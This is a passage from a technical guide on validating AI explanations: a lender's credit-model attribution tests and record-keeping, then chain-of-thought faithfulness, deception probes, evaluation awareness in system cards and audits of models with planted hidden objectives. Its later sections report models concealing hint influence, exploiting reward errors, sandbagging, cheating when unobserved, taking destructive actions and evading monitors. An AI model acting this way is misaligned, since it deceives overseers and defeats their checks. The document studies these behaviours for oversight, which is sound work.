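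A low maximum sensitivity shows that tiny differences between applicants don't produce very different explanations. It doesn't show that the explanations are right, because software that gave every applicant the same explanation would get the best possible score, zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that infidelity rose sharply when a network's layers were randomised, while maximum sensitivity hardly changed. A high value isn't always a fault either. If a boosted tree model's estimate jumps when the debt ratio passes 40 per cent, a faithful explanation must change sharply too. The tester should therefore record the change in the prediction beside the change in the explanation.

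*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanation methods on 32 datasets, using logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. The third method, feature ablation, replaces one feature at a time with its average, much like the lender's removal test. Faithfulness is scored from −1 to 1 (best), and lower sensitivity is better. The table gives the range of average scores across groups of models with similar predictive performance, for cases that all three models predicted correctly.

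| Method | Faithfulness | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.12 to 0.45 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.99 to 1.40 |
| Feature ablation | 0.81 to 0.94 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

LIME was much more stable than Kernel SHAP but less faithful, so a lender that chose its method on stability alone could pick the less accurate one. Feature ablation's high faithfulness score is partly circular because, as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, the method and the score both work by replacing features. The three methods scored almost the same on a second faithfulness measure, which is similar to the deletion test.

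Some of Kernel SHAP's instability may be sampling noise, because it was set to use only 200 samples per explanation even though one dataset had 1,776 features. Averages also hid extreme cases. In one group of models, feature ablation's average sensitivity looked moderate, but its maximum was 72.6. Models that predicted better did not reliably have better explanations.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested whether SHAP captures the direction of effects as well as their size. It applied SHAP to 116 features inside a language model, then altered those features to measure their real effects. For a simple linear classifier that used the features, SHAP's importance scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but only −0.05 with their direction. The classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with direction. A credit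 model is a very different case, but direction is crucial in a refusal letter, which must not list a factor that helped the applicant. The lender's tester should check that removing a listed reason lowers the estimated risk.

### The credit model's stability result

The lender requires two runs on the same unaltered applicants to give the same main reason for at least 95 per cent of them. In the first test, the main reason matched for 188 of the 200 applicants, or 94 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate is about 90 to 97 per cent, so the true rate could be above the threshold. The result still fails because the signed plan required a match for at least 190 applicants.

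For most of the other 12 applicants, the likely cause is that two features are nearly tied, so small random differences between the background samples can reverse their order. Using ten times as many background cases would cut this random variation to about a third but require ten times as many model runs.

The developers enlarge both background samples, and the validator draws 200 new applicants. The main reason now agrees for 197 of them (98.5 per cent), with an interval from about 96 to 99.5 per cent. This passes, and the lower end of the interval is also above the threshold.

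The fresh applicants matter because the developers had seen which of the first 200 caused problems. Rerunning the test without fixing anything would also have been misleading. A system with a true rate of 94 per cent passes about one time in three by chance, so a team that tried three times would have about a 70 per cent chance of at least one pass. The record should therefore include both tests and the change made between them. The second result can't show that the reference group is the right one, because two large samples from the wrong group would agree just as well.

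### Agreement between methods

A validator might also compare SHAP with LIME or another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all said that attribution values were not comparable between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

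The researchers turned these answers into six measures. For example, suppose SHAP ranks the applicant's features in the order late payments, debt, age, and a second method ranks them in the order debt, late payments, age. All attributions are positive, and k, the number of top features compared, is 2.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Shared top-k features ÷ k | 1 |
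| Rank agreement | Shared top-k features with the same rank ÷ k | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Shared top-k features with the same sign ÷ k | 1 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared top-k features with the same rank and sign ÷ k | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation of the two rankings | 0.5 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order ÷ all pairs | 0.67 |

A supplier could report perfect feature agreement here, even though the two methods give different main reasons. For refusal letters, the lender should use rank agreement with k = 1.

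Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some of the people, meaning their rankings tended to run in opposite directions. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which has 20 features, than on the defendant data, which has seven. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than one in ten of the top words the same rank.

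They then surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies, who each compared five pairs of explanations. When explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time it was offered and gradient times input only 7 per cent. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide when testing whether a model has learned something unexpected.

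The paper's summary states that 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. This figure covers the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules, five had no answer and two suggested measuring fidelity. The sample is too small to estimate how common each response is among practitioners.

LIME and SHAP measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Agreement between them also proves little, and developers can produce it deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), for example, makes consensus between explanations a goal of training. A validator who finds a disagreement should go back to the removal test rather than accept whichever explanation most methods support.

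### Models with known workings

The lender does have one kind of model for which the right attributions are known. In its additive challenger without pair terms, each feature j has a single curve fⱼ. If the software breaks the correlations between features, the correct attribution on the log-odds scale is:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the background data

The validator runs the explanation software on this model and compares its output with the formula. Any difference larger than sampling error points to a fault in the software or its settings. This test doesn't cover joint effects, so the validator should also program a small function with a joint effect, such as the eight-row table of estimates for the loan applicant, and check that the software returns 0.135, 0.09 and 0.015.

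Artificial data can also be used to check the tests themselves. Hooker and colleagues generated cases with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. When they deleted features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. Accuracy held when they retrained the model, until 75 per cent of the features had been deleted and they began removing the informative ones.

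For images, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* combined two objects in each picture and trained a model to classify only one of them. A correct map should highlight that object, and the maps from the methods tested did. Known-answer tests like this can rule out a broken method, but a method that passes may still fail on real credit models and medical images, which are more complicated.

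### Testing comprehension with loan officers

An accurate, stable explanation is useless if its readers misunderstand it. Ramachandram and colleagues distinguish tests in which real users do their actual work from simpler tasks with laypeople. The lender needs the first kind for its officers, and several tasks can show different kinds of understanding:

- **Reading.** The officer names the main reason shown on the display, as in the lender's requirement.
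- **Forward simulation.** The officer sees the applicant's data and the explanation, with the output hidden, and predicts whether the system recommends refusal. ISO/IEC TS 6254 has a related term, simulatability, for people's ability to work out the output in their heads from the information provided.
- **Counterfactual.** The officer says whether the recommendation would change if one factor were different. The tester finds the correct answer by running the model.
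- **Confidence.** The officer rates how sure they are of each answer. Confidence should be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

The counterfactual task can reveal a misreading that the reading task does not. An officer who subtracts the attribution for late payments from the estimate gets 0.34 − 0.135 = 0.205 and concludes that, with typical late payments, the applicant would still be above the refusal cut-off of 0.20. The model's average estimate in that case is 0.17, which is below the cut-off. If many officers make this mistake, the display needs a warning or a separate counterfactual.

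Participants should be officers who will use the system, with varied experience, and none should have helped to design the display. Each should judge comparable cases with and without the explanation, in random order. An experienced officer can often guess the model's output from the file alone, so the difference between the two scores shows what the explanation adds. Very small samples can't support firm conclusions. The study of driver monitoring had only five participants, so its exact test could not produce a p-value below 0.0625, and its comparisons were exploratory.

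An officer who guessed among three factors would reach the lender's threshold of nine correct answers in ten less than once in 2,000 attempts, so a pass is strong evidence that an officer can read the display. But if all 20 officers must pass, even a capable group will probably fail. If every officer reads 95 per cent of displays correctly, each has about a 91 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that all 20 pass is only about 17 per cent. Requiring 18 passes instead would raise the group's chance of meeting the requirement to about 75 per cent. The validator should do this calculation before the test, while the lender can still change the rule without knowing which officers would benefit.

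Officers can rate the display for clarity and usefulness after they finish the tasks, but the results need to list those ratings separately. If officers give a bar chart 4.6 out of 5 but read only seven in ten charts correctly, the chart has failed. High ratings would make that failure more worrying, because officers who like a display have little reason to question their reading of it.

Explanations for refused applicants need a separate test, because these applicants see a letter instead of a chart and have no training. The lender can show draft letters to people who resemble its applicants, then ask them to state the main reason for the refusal in their own words and say what they would do before applying again. Two people who don't know which letter each participant saw should score the answers independently, and the lender should report how often they agree.

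## Explanation evidence for large language models

The lender's credit model has three inputs, so a tester can remove each one and see how the estimate changes. Suppose the lender also uses a large language model to read six months of an applicant's bank statements and write a short note rating how stable their income is. The US model risk guidance for banks excludes generative AI, but the lender still needs to know whether the rating is based on the right information.

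Feature attribution is a poor tool for this. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the statements might contain 10,000 of them. One token means little alone, and deleting it can leave text unlike anything in the training data. Shapley calculations use combinations of tokens, and with that many tokens, any practical sample covers almost none of the possible combinations. The output is also harder to explain than a single score, because the model writes its note one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. Even perfect attributions would show which words mattered but not why. Two models could rely equally on an applicant's salary payments, one because they arrive every month and the other because the employer is famous.

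Attribution still works for large pieces of text. The validator can remove all the salary payments, or change the applicant's name, and run the model again to see whether the output changes. To find out what happens between the input and the output, developers use the model's written reasoning and measurements of its internal computation.

### Does the reasoning text mention what changed the answer?

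A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an explanation, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it includes everything that influenced the answer. The usual test of its faithfulness plants an influence that the tester knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
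2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of their reasoning texts acknowledge the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the number of switches with an acknowledgement divided by the total number of switches. Some models also switch at random, so Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, divide the rate by a correction factor:

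α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) × p]

Here n is the number of options, p is the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer, and q is the share on which it switches to some other answer. With four options, p = 0.20 and q = 0.04, the model would switch to the hinted answer by chance on about 2 per cent of questions. The factor is then 0.9, and a raw rate of 45 per cent becomes 50 per cent.

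Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint, including a pattern in earlier examples and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning text mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39 per cent. Unfaithful texts were longer on average than faithful ones, so a validator shouldn't treat length as a sign of completeness. The team also trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints, but in most settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

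These rates describe models from early 2025. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each kind, making 41,832 runs in total. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size.

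The scoring method also affects the result. The scorer must decide whether a text acknowledges a hint or merely repeats it, and Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A supplier's figure of 80 per cent therefore means little without the scoring rule and a sample of the texts. The result also depends on which text is scored. In a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it in their answers, but answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, a loan officer who sees only the finished note will miss influences that the reasoning would have revealed.

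*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints, partly by asking paired questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" A model that argues for "yes" both times has given at least one argument that did not determine its answer. This happened in 13 per cent of pairs with GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, the model that acknowledged a quarter of the hints in the hint-based test. The two tests detect different failures, so neither rate is a general measure of how far to trust a model's stated reasoning.

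The lender can adapt the hint test to its own task. In a hypothetical trial, the validator takes 400 files that the model did not rate "stable" and adds a line to each saying that a branch manager expects a stable rating. The model changes 60 of the ratings to "stable". A neutral line of the same length changes only six, so the manager's opinion affects the ratings. That is a fault in the model whether or not its reasoning mentions the manager. The reasoning does so in 33 of the 60 cases, so a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed the manager's remark in the other 27.

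### Why reasoning text may become less useful

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete and still help a reader catch misconduct. For example, if a model has to plan a fraud in writing, a monitor can stop it even if the text omits some other influence on the model. Researchers use the term monitorability for the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

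That advantage depends on the model needing to write down its reasoning and not tailoring it to the monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) studied one measure for each condition. No-CoT capability is how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought. CoT controllability is how well it follows instructions about what its chain of thought contains, such as to leave out a certain word.

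They found that no-CoT capability improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in a text:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenₜ | earlier tokens) ]

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers work to reduce perplexity during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so ordinary progress also makes written reasoning less necessary. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, can increase controllability, as can training on text that other models wrote.

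Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can control its reasoning text may not tend to mislead. They still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI published a more reassuring result, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. A validator therefore can't assume that a finding about one generation of models holds for the next. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

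In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026), an outside commentator, wants all leading developers to publish how perplexity relates to the length of task their models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a fuller set of disclosures, treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions with an indicator for each. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm, which would fail if the monitor were weak or colluded with the model. When several indicators show a problem, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. A firm that relies on reading a model's reasoning could use this structure for its own records, because a single faithfulness rate doesn't show which part of the monitoring has failed.

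### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Developers with access to a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a text. If h is the list of activations at one layer, a **probe** is a small classifier that estimates from h whether some property is present:

probability = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and training on labelled examples sets w and b. TCAV trains the same kind of classifier to find the direction for stripes in an image model. A probe for a language model might be trained to detect deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a threshold at which their probe raised a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary chats. At that threshold, the probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses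 in their tests, but they still considered it insufficient as a robust defence. With the same false alarm rate, a service with a million ordinary chats a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.

Like TCAV, a probe can find only what the tester thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** learns its own set of concepts. It rewrites h as a long list of numbers f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list:

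f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term in the last line penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many concepts at once. Researchers call the entries of f "features", although they are learned concepts and not inputs like debt ratio. Researchers name each feature by interpreting the texts that activate it most strongly, and the name can be wrong. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so examining only the autoencoder's concepts misses anything it fails to capture.

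In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests in styles absent from the training examples. Linear probes on the model's activations did almost perfectly. A classifier that used a single autoencoder concept could not fit the training data well. One that combined about 20 concepts could, but it was still clearly worse than the linear probes on requests in unfamiliar styles. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give autoencoder research lower priority.

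These results are evidence against using sparse autoencoders when a tester already knows which property to test for and has labelled examples. They are weaker evidence against using the method when nobody knows what to look for, and the team still saw a use for it in exploring unfamiliar data.

Both methods show that information is present in the activations, which doesn't prove that the model uses it. **Steering** tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

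h′ = h + αv

The direction v can come from a probe or an autoencoder. α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. If suppressing the concept "this is a test" changes the model's behaviour, the concept probably influenced that behaviour. But a large α can also damage the model in general, so as a control, the tester should repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size.

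### How a model adds 36 and 59

An **attribution graph** traces the steps between a prompt and an answer. In Anthropic's method, researchers first train a readable substitute for part of the model's computation, built from sparse concepts like those of an autoencoder. For a single prompt, software then draws each active concept as a node and links it to the later concepts and output tokens it affects. Extra nodes represent the parts of the computation that the substitute does not reproduce. Researchers remove weak links, group related concepts and use steering to check whether the original model responds as expected from the graph.

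*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used such graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The study found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they produce 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

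The answer was right, and the method the model described would have produced it, but the graph showed a different method. In the terms of ISO/IEC TS 6254, the model gave a justification instead of a rationale, probably because it learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately. The model gave this explanation after the answer. If it had written out the columns first, that text would have become part of its input, and the answer might have depended on it.

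Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the method is far from a routine test. They describe their published cases as successes, and even in those cases a graph captures only part of the computation. If a supplier includes a graph in a validation file, the validator should ask how many prompts the supplier tried and what happened with the rest.

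### Internal measurements in system cards

A system card is the report an AI developer publishes on the testing of a model at release. Developers include internal measurements in these reports largely because of test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when its activations or reasoning indicate that it has recognized a test may not behave as well in real use, and its text may not mention the test.

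Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, contains an early example of explanation evidence. In about 13 per cent of the automated audit's transcripts, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders to compare snapshots of the model from different points in training, and found that concepts related to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger. Suppressing such concepts made misbehaviour more common in some tests. Anthropic concluded that test awareness probably explained part of the model's good behaviour but was unlikely to explain all of it. The suppression experiment is better evidence than the count of remarks because it changed the suspected cause.

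For the Claude Mythos Preview card, released in April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used attribution to find which concepts affected an output, according to the notes *White-Box Interpretability*. Attribution works better on these concepts than on raw tokens because each concept has a name, such as "avoiding suspicion" or "security bypass". *Evaluation Awareness* reports internal signs that the model was considering that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural suite. Explicit remarks about testing were also about 30 per cent more frequent than with Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed this mostly to more refusals and different wording, so the number of remarks can change without a change in the model's reasoning about tests.

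In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. The model's activations indicated that it represented these actions as transgressions while carrying them out, which suggests a different fix from the one for a model that doesn't know the rules. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the September card for Mythos 5.1 again found test awareness that the model did not express, and fabrication that it appeared to represent as fabrication.

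In the same card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". The reason it gave for the change was recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not the measurements inside the model. Its argument for the rating, in the *Risk Report* (2026), is effectively a safety case and lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

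Anthropic's newest models are Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, one underlying model with two sets of safeguards, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. For the card, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects test awareness to a concrete choice by the model. An analysis by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these shares of transcripts at that level:

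| Model | Share scoring 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The analysis includes the objection that the card gives little indication of in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changes behaviour. The objection is sound, because a model could treat 43 per cent of audits as tests and behave the same way in all of them, or it could misbehave in most of the situations it takes to be real. The risk rating stayed at "low", and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

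A steering experiment could estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of scenarios normally, in 4 per cent when researchers suppress its test awareness, and in 1.5 per cent when they suppress a random direction in its activations. The estimated effect of test awareness would be about 2.5 percentage points, the difference between the two suppression results.

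Outsiders can only vary the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test in an environment that tempts models to cheat. When a line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, the cheating rate of Fable 5.2 fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Some cheating cases at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader, because the model's account of its solution seemed honest, but the code used different numbers from those in the account.

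OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) measures test awareness by counting "verbalized metagaming" in the model's reasoning text, meaning reasoning about how someone will grade or reward the model. The card's main alignment evidence was a honeypot test, which planted an opportunity to cheat. Astra never took it, while the earlier model Sol took it most of the time. The critique *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of these cases, so its restraint might not carry over to real work. In an update to the card six days after release, OpenAI acknowledged that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. According to Forkast, the outside tester Apollo Research found test awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort.

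Counting remarks in the reasoning works only if the reasoning remains informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to. It reports no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text, and says Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The comparison with Sol concerns the model's tendencies rather than the capabilities examined in the evasion tests, and a monitor has to work even if those tendencies change.

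Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a predecessor of the current Gemini 4, relied on behavioural tests. The model succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. In one, the model had to work out how often someone oversees it. Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability level that would trigger further safeguards.

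| Card | Evidence | Developer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Concepts inside the model, with steering | Test awareness explains some of the good behaviour, but probably not all |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Behaviour on awareness challenges | Below the capability level of concern |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Remarks in the reasoning text and evasion tests | Fewer violations, but monitors can fail under adversarial conditions |
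| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Judge's scores of internal evidence | Misalignment risk remains low |

The percentages in these cards come from different scenarios and scoring rules, so only the four Claude scores from 32 to 43 per cent, which share a scale, can be compared directly.

### Auditing exercises with a planted fault

A validator can't tell from a system card whether the tools would have found a serious fault, because nobody knows which faults the model had. Auditing exercises solve this problem by planting a fault, as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags in X-rays.

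Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, the programs that score outputs during training. They first gave it documents describing 52 invented errors, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model exploited such errors to get high scores, including errors it had not practised on, but did not admit this when asked. Four teams who did not know about the objective then had three days to investigate the model.

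Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and they used methods that included sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. With four teams, the exercise can't separate the value of looking inside the model from that of reading the training data. It suggests, though, that a customer with ordinary query access, like the lender, is in the weakest position to find a hidden objective.

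Later exercises replaced the human teams with AI agents or used more models. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI investigator the same kind of model, one with a hidden objective. Single investigations identified the objective 13 per cent of the time, and an agent that combined the findings of many parallel investigations did so 42 per cent of the time. Repeating an audit and pooling the results can therefore help a great deal, and a single audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

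*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to compare tools by providing 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation, which the models do not disclose when asked. An investigating agent tried to identify the behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools that examined a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only sent prompts, especially those that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Some tools that did well on their own did not improve the agent's results. A supplier's evidence that a probe is accurate therefore does not show that an auditor will find more faults by using it.

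The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) gives another reason for caution. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on tests), and another team could not reliably tell which. Methods that examined the models' internals looked more promising than behavioural ones but still made mistakes. Additional training on a correct demonstration recovered the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved honest models as well, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

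Planted faults may be easier or harder to find than those that arise in ordinary training. At least one case suggests that routine audits can miss faults that arise in training. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that a version of Opus that learned to cheat for rewards when Anthropic trained it passed the company's automated alignment assessment, and that its overall score improved slightly. The same commentary criticizes the audit of Mythos 5.1 for using one AI model to question another and an AI model to judge the result. Anthropic lists gaps in that audit, including very long tasks, impossible tasks and situations with several agents.

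### What the EU code of practice asks providers to document

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has imposed separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many uses. Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter contains a documentation form that covers a model's architecture, its training process and data, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. The form does not require providers to explain why the model produces particular outputs.

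The safety and security chapter is more demanding, but it applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". A provider that signs it must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the market. The report covers:

- the model's capabilities and tendencies, and how the provider intends it to behave;
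- the provider's reasons for concluding that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold;
- the evaluations and their results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- the safety measures and their limitations, and any reports from external evaluators.

The samples are useful for explanation evidence because an official can read them and judge whether the provider's scoring was fair. The code also mentions reasoning text in its examples of safety measures, which include filtering out training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful and developing ways to make reasoning transparent.

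In 2025, researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, writes that the EU code turns this request into a filing to the AI Office. That is a reasonable reading where a provider relies on reasoning monitors to keep a risk acceptable, because the report must then justify that reliance and describe its limits. But the code sets no measure of monitorability or minimum score. It also doesn't require probes, autoencoders or any other method of examining a model's internals, so two providers could comply with very different evidence.

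Signatories send the report to the AI Office and need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. A lender that buys access to the model may therefore never see the evaluations. The evaluations also cover dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the lender could not use them to check whether a branch manager's remark changes an income rating.

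## Writing the explanation results into the validation record

The lender's credit model failed its first stability test and passed the second. An auditor reviewing this two years later may find that the developers have left and the lender has replaced the model. The record must contain enough detail for the auditor to repeat the test and get the same numbers, and to challenge the test, for instance by checking whether the explanations still pass with a different reference group.

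### A complete entry and a weak one

The table compares two invented entries for the stability requirement, a full one and the single sentence "SHAP was applied to the credit model and the explanations were stable." The file fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so the same seed, software and data give the same draw.

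| Field | Complete entry | Weak entry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | EXP-02: the main reason must agree between two runs with different background data for at least 95% of 200 applicants. Head of validation signed the plan on 7 September 2026, before any run. | Not stated |
| Model | Default model 3.2, fingerprint 9f4c07e1 | "The credit model" |
| Data | Held-out applications, data version 2026-08 | Not stated |
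| Method and settings | TreeSHAP, shap package 0.48.0. Correlations between features broken. Attributions on the probability scale. | "SHAP" |
| Background data | Two random samples of all 2025 applicants. First test: 100 cases each, seeds 11 and 12. Retest: 1,000 each, seeds 21 and 22. Copies in the archive. | Not stated |
| Sample | First test: 200 applicants, seed 31, including 41 refused. Retest: 200 new applicants, seed 32, including 39 refused. | Not stated |
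| First result, 14 September | 188 of 200 agreed (94%, 95% interval 90 to 97). Refused applicants: 36 of 41. **Fail**, since the plan required 190. | Not stated |
| Cause and change | In 10 of the 12 mismatches, the two largest attributions were less than 0.01 apart. Cause of the other two unknown. Developers enlarged the background samples in the test and in the live system. Model and threshold unchanged. | Not stated |
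| Retest, 5 October | 197 of 200 agreed (98.5%, interval 96 to 99.5). Refused applicants: 38 of 39 (97%, interval 87 to 99.5). **Pass.** | "Stable" |
| Known limits | Does not show that the reasons are faithful (see EXP-01) or that all applicants are the right reference group. Few refused applicants. Valid for model 3.2 only. | Not stated |
| Reviewer and date | P. Doyle, validation analyst, ran both tests. H. Brandt, head of validation, reviewed and signed on 9 October 2026. | Not stated |

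A reviewer can't tell from the weak entry whether the software kept or broke the correlations between features, a difference that can change the reasons in a refusal letter. "Stable" could describe either the failed result of 94 per cent or the later 98.5 per cent. The reviewer also can't tell whether the team ran the test once or reported the best of several runs.

A reviewer can question specific points in the full entry. Agreement among refused applicants could be as low as 87 per cent, so the reviewer might ask for a larger test of that group. The reviewer can also check that the live system uses 1,000 background cases. If it still uses 100, the retest doesn't apply to the letters the lender sends.

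Anyone who reruns the retest with the archived files and seeds should get exactly 197 matches. With new applicants and seeds, the number will vary. If the true rate is 98.5 per cent, fewer than 193 matches would occur only about once in 100 reruns, so a result of 185 would mean something has changed.

Faithfulness and comprehension need separate entries, with some different fields. The comprehension entry replaces the background data with the version of the display, the questions and how the lender chose loan officers for the test. An entry on image heat maps would give the baseline image, and one on a language model would give the prompt and the scoring rule.

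### What four published templates leave out

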